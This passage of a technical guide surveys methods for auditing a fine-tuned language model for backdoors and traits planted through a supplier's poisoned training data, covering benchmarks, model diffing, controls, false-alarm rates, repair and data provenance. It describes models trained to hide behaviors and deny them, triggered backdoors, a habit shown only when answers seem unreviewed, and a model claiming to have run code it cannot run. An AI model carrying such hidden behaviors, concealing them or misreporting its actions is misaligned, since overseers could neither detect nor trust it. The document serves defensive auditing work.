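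An auditor who knew both got loyal behavior from the trained models in 40% to 50% of Petri's runs. But the smallest model seemed loyal in 70% of runs before it was trained to be loyal. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated a fully informed audit of the middle-sized model using the names of four other politicians. With their fixed questions, they detected loyalty to the right politician 18% of the time and to the others 4% to 8% of the time. A false target can thus serve as a control when no clean model is available.

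*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors and further training not to reveal it when asked. A language model acting as investigator could chat with the tested model and, in some runs, use one extra tool. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 30.9% when it could also read summaries of Petri's conversations. Those summaries often led it to look for problems the tested model didn't have. The best tool, which had the tested model continue a varied set of raw texts, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

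That improvement came mostly from models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. For models that learned it from sample conversations and had the stronger training against revealing it, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The supplier's question-and-answer pairs are closer to sample conversations than to those documents. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would flag a clean model.

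### Comparing the model before and after training

Questioning a model can reveal only what appears in its answers. In an example from *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), fine-tuning had taught a model to assume that its user was a woman. Two methods that compared its answers with the original model's missed this and reported a general loss of quality.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations instead. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

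$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\big).$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation in the middle layer at token $j$ of text $x_i$. The researchers translated each average into the words it most resembled. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated requests. With an average added, a student model that had picked up a preference for cats from number lists began to write about "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

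With these results and five questions to the models, an investigator based on GPT-5 identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. Without the results, the best investigator identified it in 39%, using 50 questions. For the cat lover, the investigator with the results needed no questions.

But these models had trained on narrow data, whereas a supplier's 50,000 pairs cover many subjects. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training documents with an equal amount of unrelated web text, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded the grade given for naming the broad topic. Ordinary training as a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

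*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores a model gives to every possible next token before and after fine-tuning. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, it lists the tokens whose scores rose most, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes, for example, may score "cake" a little higher everywhere, even where it would never write the word. On mixed data, the method found more relevant words than activation differences did at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part training data. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to more than a third of the biases.

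Both methods could easily miss a backdoor, because ordinary web text seldom contains the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor, for example, the student's activations hardly shifted without the trigger name, so averaging over random text would probably have missed the backdoor.

An investigator with access to a model's internals doesn't always use it well. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, five tools that use this access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training against confession. The worst tool pushed the activations of the model under investigation toward honesty. Models then often reported faults they didn't have, and the success rate across all models fell to 22.3%.

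#### Testing how quickly the model learns a behavior

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found a test that doesn't need the trigger. They briefly train the suspect on open examples of a suspected behavior, but let only a small, random share of the weights change. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden form should learn to show it everywhere sooner than one that doesn't. If $e_p$ is how strongly the model shows the behavior after training a share $p$ of the weights, the result is

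$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1},$$

where $e_1$ is the result of the same training with every weight free to change.

The researchers gave five models a bad habit that appeared only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from controls without the habit. Training 3% to 10% of the weights clearly separated most of them from the controls. The method also worked on a released model, Qwen3.6, which sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. With 5% of the adjustable weights, $R$ was 0.64 for this habit and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an extensive search had never found in the model.

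If the share of weights is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behavior. The auditor also has to guess the behavior, though the guess can be rough. Seven models from *AuditBench* stood out from the original model even when the training examples were only on a related topic. But Kane and colleagues had chosen those seven because their hidden behavior was clear, and they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

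### What clean controls add

Many tests that look inside a model return something even when there is no trait to find. The weight lens, for example, always ranks some word first. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* solves this with ten neutral students. If $s(w)$ is a word's score, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of that word's score among the neutral students, the suspect's detection score is

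$$\max_w \frac{s(w) - \mu_w}{\sigma_w}.$$

The largest value across nearly 12,700 words will be high even for a clean student, so the researchers also computed the score for each neutral student, leaving that student out of the average. All 54 students with a trait scored higher than every neutral student. This is the clearest separation in any of these audits, but the traits were simple ones, such as a color or an animal, and all the training data came from the biased teacher. The lens also identifies a subject better than an attitude. One list of top words began with "kitten", and in a related test, students of a teacher that hated cats often named the cat as an animal they loved.

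Without such controls, researchers can mistake ordinary effects of training for planted ones. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a feature that seems unique to the fine-tuned model may be an old feature whose direction has rotated. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a 0% false positive rate for a method that looks for new features, but it defines a false positive as an altered model in which the method found nothing useful. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the method would flag clean models.

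Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, did measure false alarms. Their auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data and question the model from before and after fine-tuning. It audited each of eight attacks built from individually harmless examples, and each of five benign datasets, 20 times. With all its tools, it detected attacks 56.2% of the time at a false alarm rate of 1%. That rate is one false alarm in 100 benign audits, so the true rate could be several times higher. A newer model would probably detect more attacks.

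The auditor did worst on number lists from a misaligned teacher. When it caught them, it had often mistaken the request to give only numbers for an attempt to get around the model's safeguards. Some alarms about benign datasets were partly justified, since a model trained on Kashmiri text had become slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests. With a smaller set of tools, having another auditor review ten separate audits raised the detection rate without any false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%.

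Even a 1% false alarm rate is high if poisoning is rare. If one dataset in 100 is poisoned, then among 10,000 datasets the auditor would catch about 56 of the 100 poisoned ones and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 clean ones, so most alarms would be false.

### What to do about the supplier's pairs

A good control is a copy of the same base model, trained with the same settings on the same 50,000 questions, but with answers from a source the team trusts. Several controls are better than one. Suppose five controls recommend a certain company in 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 9% of their answers, and the trial model does so in 18% (invented figures). That is 11 points above the controls' average, more than six times the spread expected between clean runs. A rate of 10% would be unremarkable. The team should count the result as a finding only if it holds on new questions and in a second trial run.

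If removing a contractor's pairs weakens the behavior, the team should drop all of that contractor's work. Suppose 1,500 of the contractor's 5,000 pairs are poisoned and a filter catches 60% of them, far better than any filter did on Phantom Transfer. That leaves 600 poisoned pairs, more than the 500 number lists that were enough for a backdoor. Dropping all 5,000 pairs leaves none of the poisoned ones and loses 3,500 good pairs, or 7% of the dataset. Because the loss is so small, a strong suspicion is reason enough to drop a source, though not to accuse anyone. If the behavior comes from every contractor's pairs, the team should drop the supplier.

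The team should then retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on any of the supplier's data. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data is less safe because some backdoors survive this almost intact.

Removing a direction from the model is an alternative when retraining costs too much, as it may after pretraining. For traits passed on through number lists, Blank and colleagues found that removing the student's learned direction while it answered eliminated nearly all of the effect at several LoRA settings. Minder and colleagues tried a gentler change, which resets only the part of the activation along $\hat v$, the direction of the average difference (scaled to length 1), to its value in the original model:

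$$h' = h^{\text{after}} - \big((h^{\text{after}} - h^{\text{before}})\cdot \hat v\big)\,\hat v.$$

They did this to study the trace, not to repair a model. All three models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. So a direction estimated this way also includes some of what the model learned from the data's overt content, and removing it may undo part of the training the team wanted. The strength of the edit also matters. In STIFLE's removal step, too large an edit brought the preference back. For a backdoor, the team would need to know the trigger to estimate the direction.

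The table compares the extra training for each step, where 1 is a run on all 50,000 pairs.

| Step | Extra training |
|---|---|
| Direct questions, activation differences, Diff Mining | 0 |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning, for each suspected behavior | about 1 |
| Five clean controls | 5 |
| Retraining without one contractor's 5,000 pairs | 0.9 |
| Removing a direction | 0 |

The figure for limited-parameter fine-tuning assumes one pass through the data per run and the settings that Kane and colleagues used on *AuditBench* models. They trained seven different shares of the weights, with five repeats for each share on each of two models. Each run took 100 steps of eight examples, for 56,000 examples in all. The clean controls need the most compute, but the team can reuse them for every test and later to check the repair. Removing a direction needs no training, but the team would have to estimate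 a new direction for its next model, while a cleaned dataset works for any model.

### Confirming the repair

The repaired model should behave like the clean controls, which may also show some of the behavior. If the controls recommend the company in 5% to 9% of their answers, a rate of 7% is a success, and 0% suggests the repair has overcorrected. The team should use fresh questions and a second random seed, as when tracing the behavior, and check that the model still does its job.

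The team should then repeat the test that first exposed the behavior, because a repair can hide a behavior without removing it. Limited-parameter fine-tuning might also be useful. If the repaired model relearns the behavior from a few examples that show it openly, and does so much faster than the controls, the repair probably didn't fully remove it.

Even when the team knows a backdoor's trigger, it may need many tries to see the behavior. If none of $n$ tries produces it, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the weakest version of the agent backdoor ran the attacker's command in 0.07% of tries. At that rate, the team would need about 4,300 tries with the trigger to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

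If the trigger is unknown, more tries don't help much. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that the data contains a backdoor, and its list of possible triggers has a 30% chance of including the right one. Even if the audit never misses a backdoor when it uses the right trigger, finding nothing lowers the 10% only to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.70}{0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.90} \approx 7.2\%.$$

Only a better list of triggers, or a test that doesn't depend on triggers, would change this, so asking each question a thousand times instead of ten wouldn't help.

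### Records that make removal possible

The team can drop a contractor's work only if it knows which pairs the contractor wrote and where they went. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came from with tests of the dataset and of the trained model. To withdraw a source later, the records need to include:

- an identifier for each pair, computed from its content, so that nobody can alter the pair unnoticed
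- the person who wrote it, or the model, with its version and system prompt, and for a recorded agent run, the websites and tools the agent used
- the original of any pair that someone paraphrased, translated or corrected
- the pairs that the supplier rejected and its reasons, since an attacker can poison a dataset by selection alone
- every training run that used the pair, with its settings and a saved copy of the model from before the run
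- every dataset written by a model that had trained on the pair

The last item is easy to overlook. Suppose the team's trial model wrote 20,000 answers for another project before anyone suspected the contractor. Deleting the contractor's 5,000 pairs would not remove those answers, which may carry the same trait even if none of them mentions the company.

A dishonest supplier can invent most of its part of these records, so the team should compute the identifiers itself on delivery and ask for the writers' names before it suspects anything. The supplier could still put false names on the pairs, but it couldn't change them later to protect a contractor under investigation.
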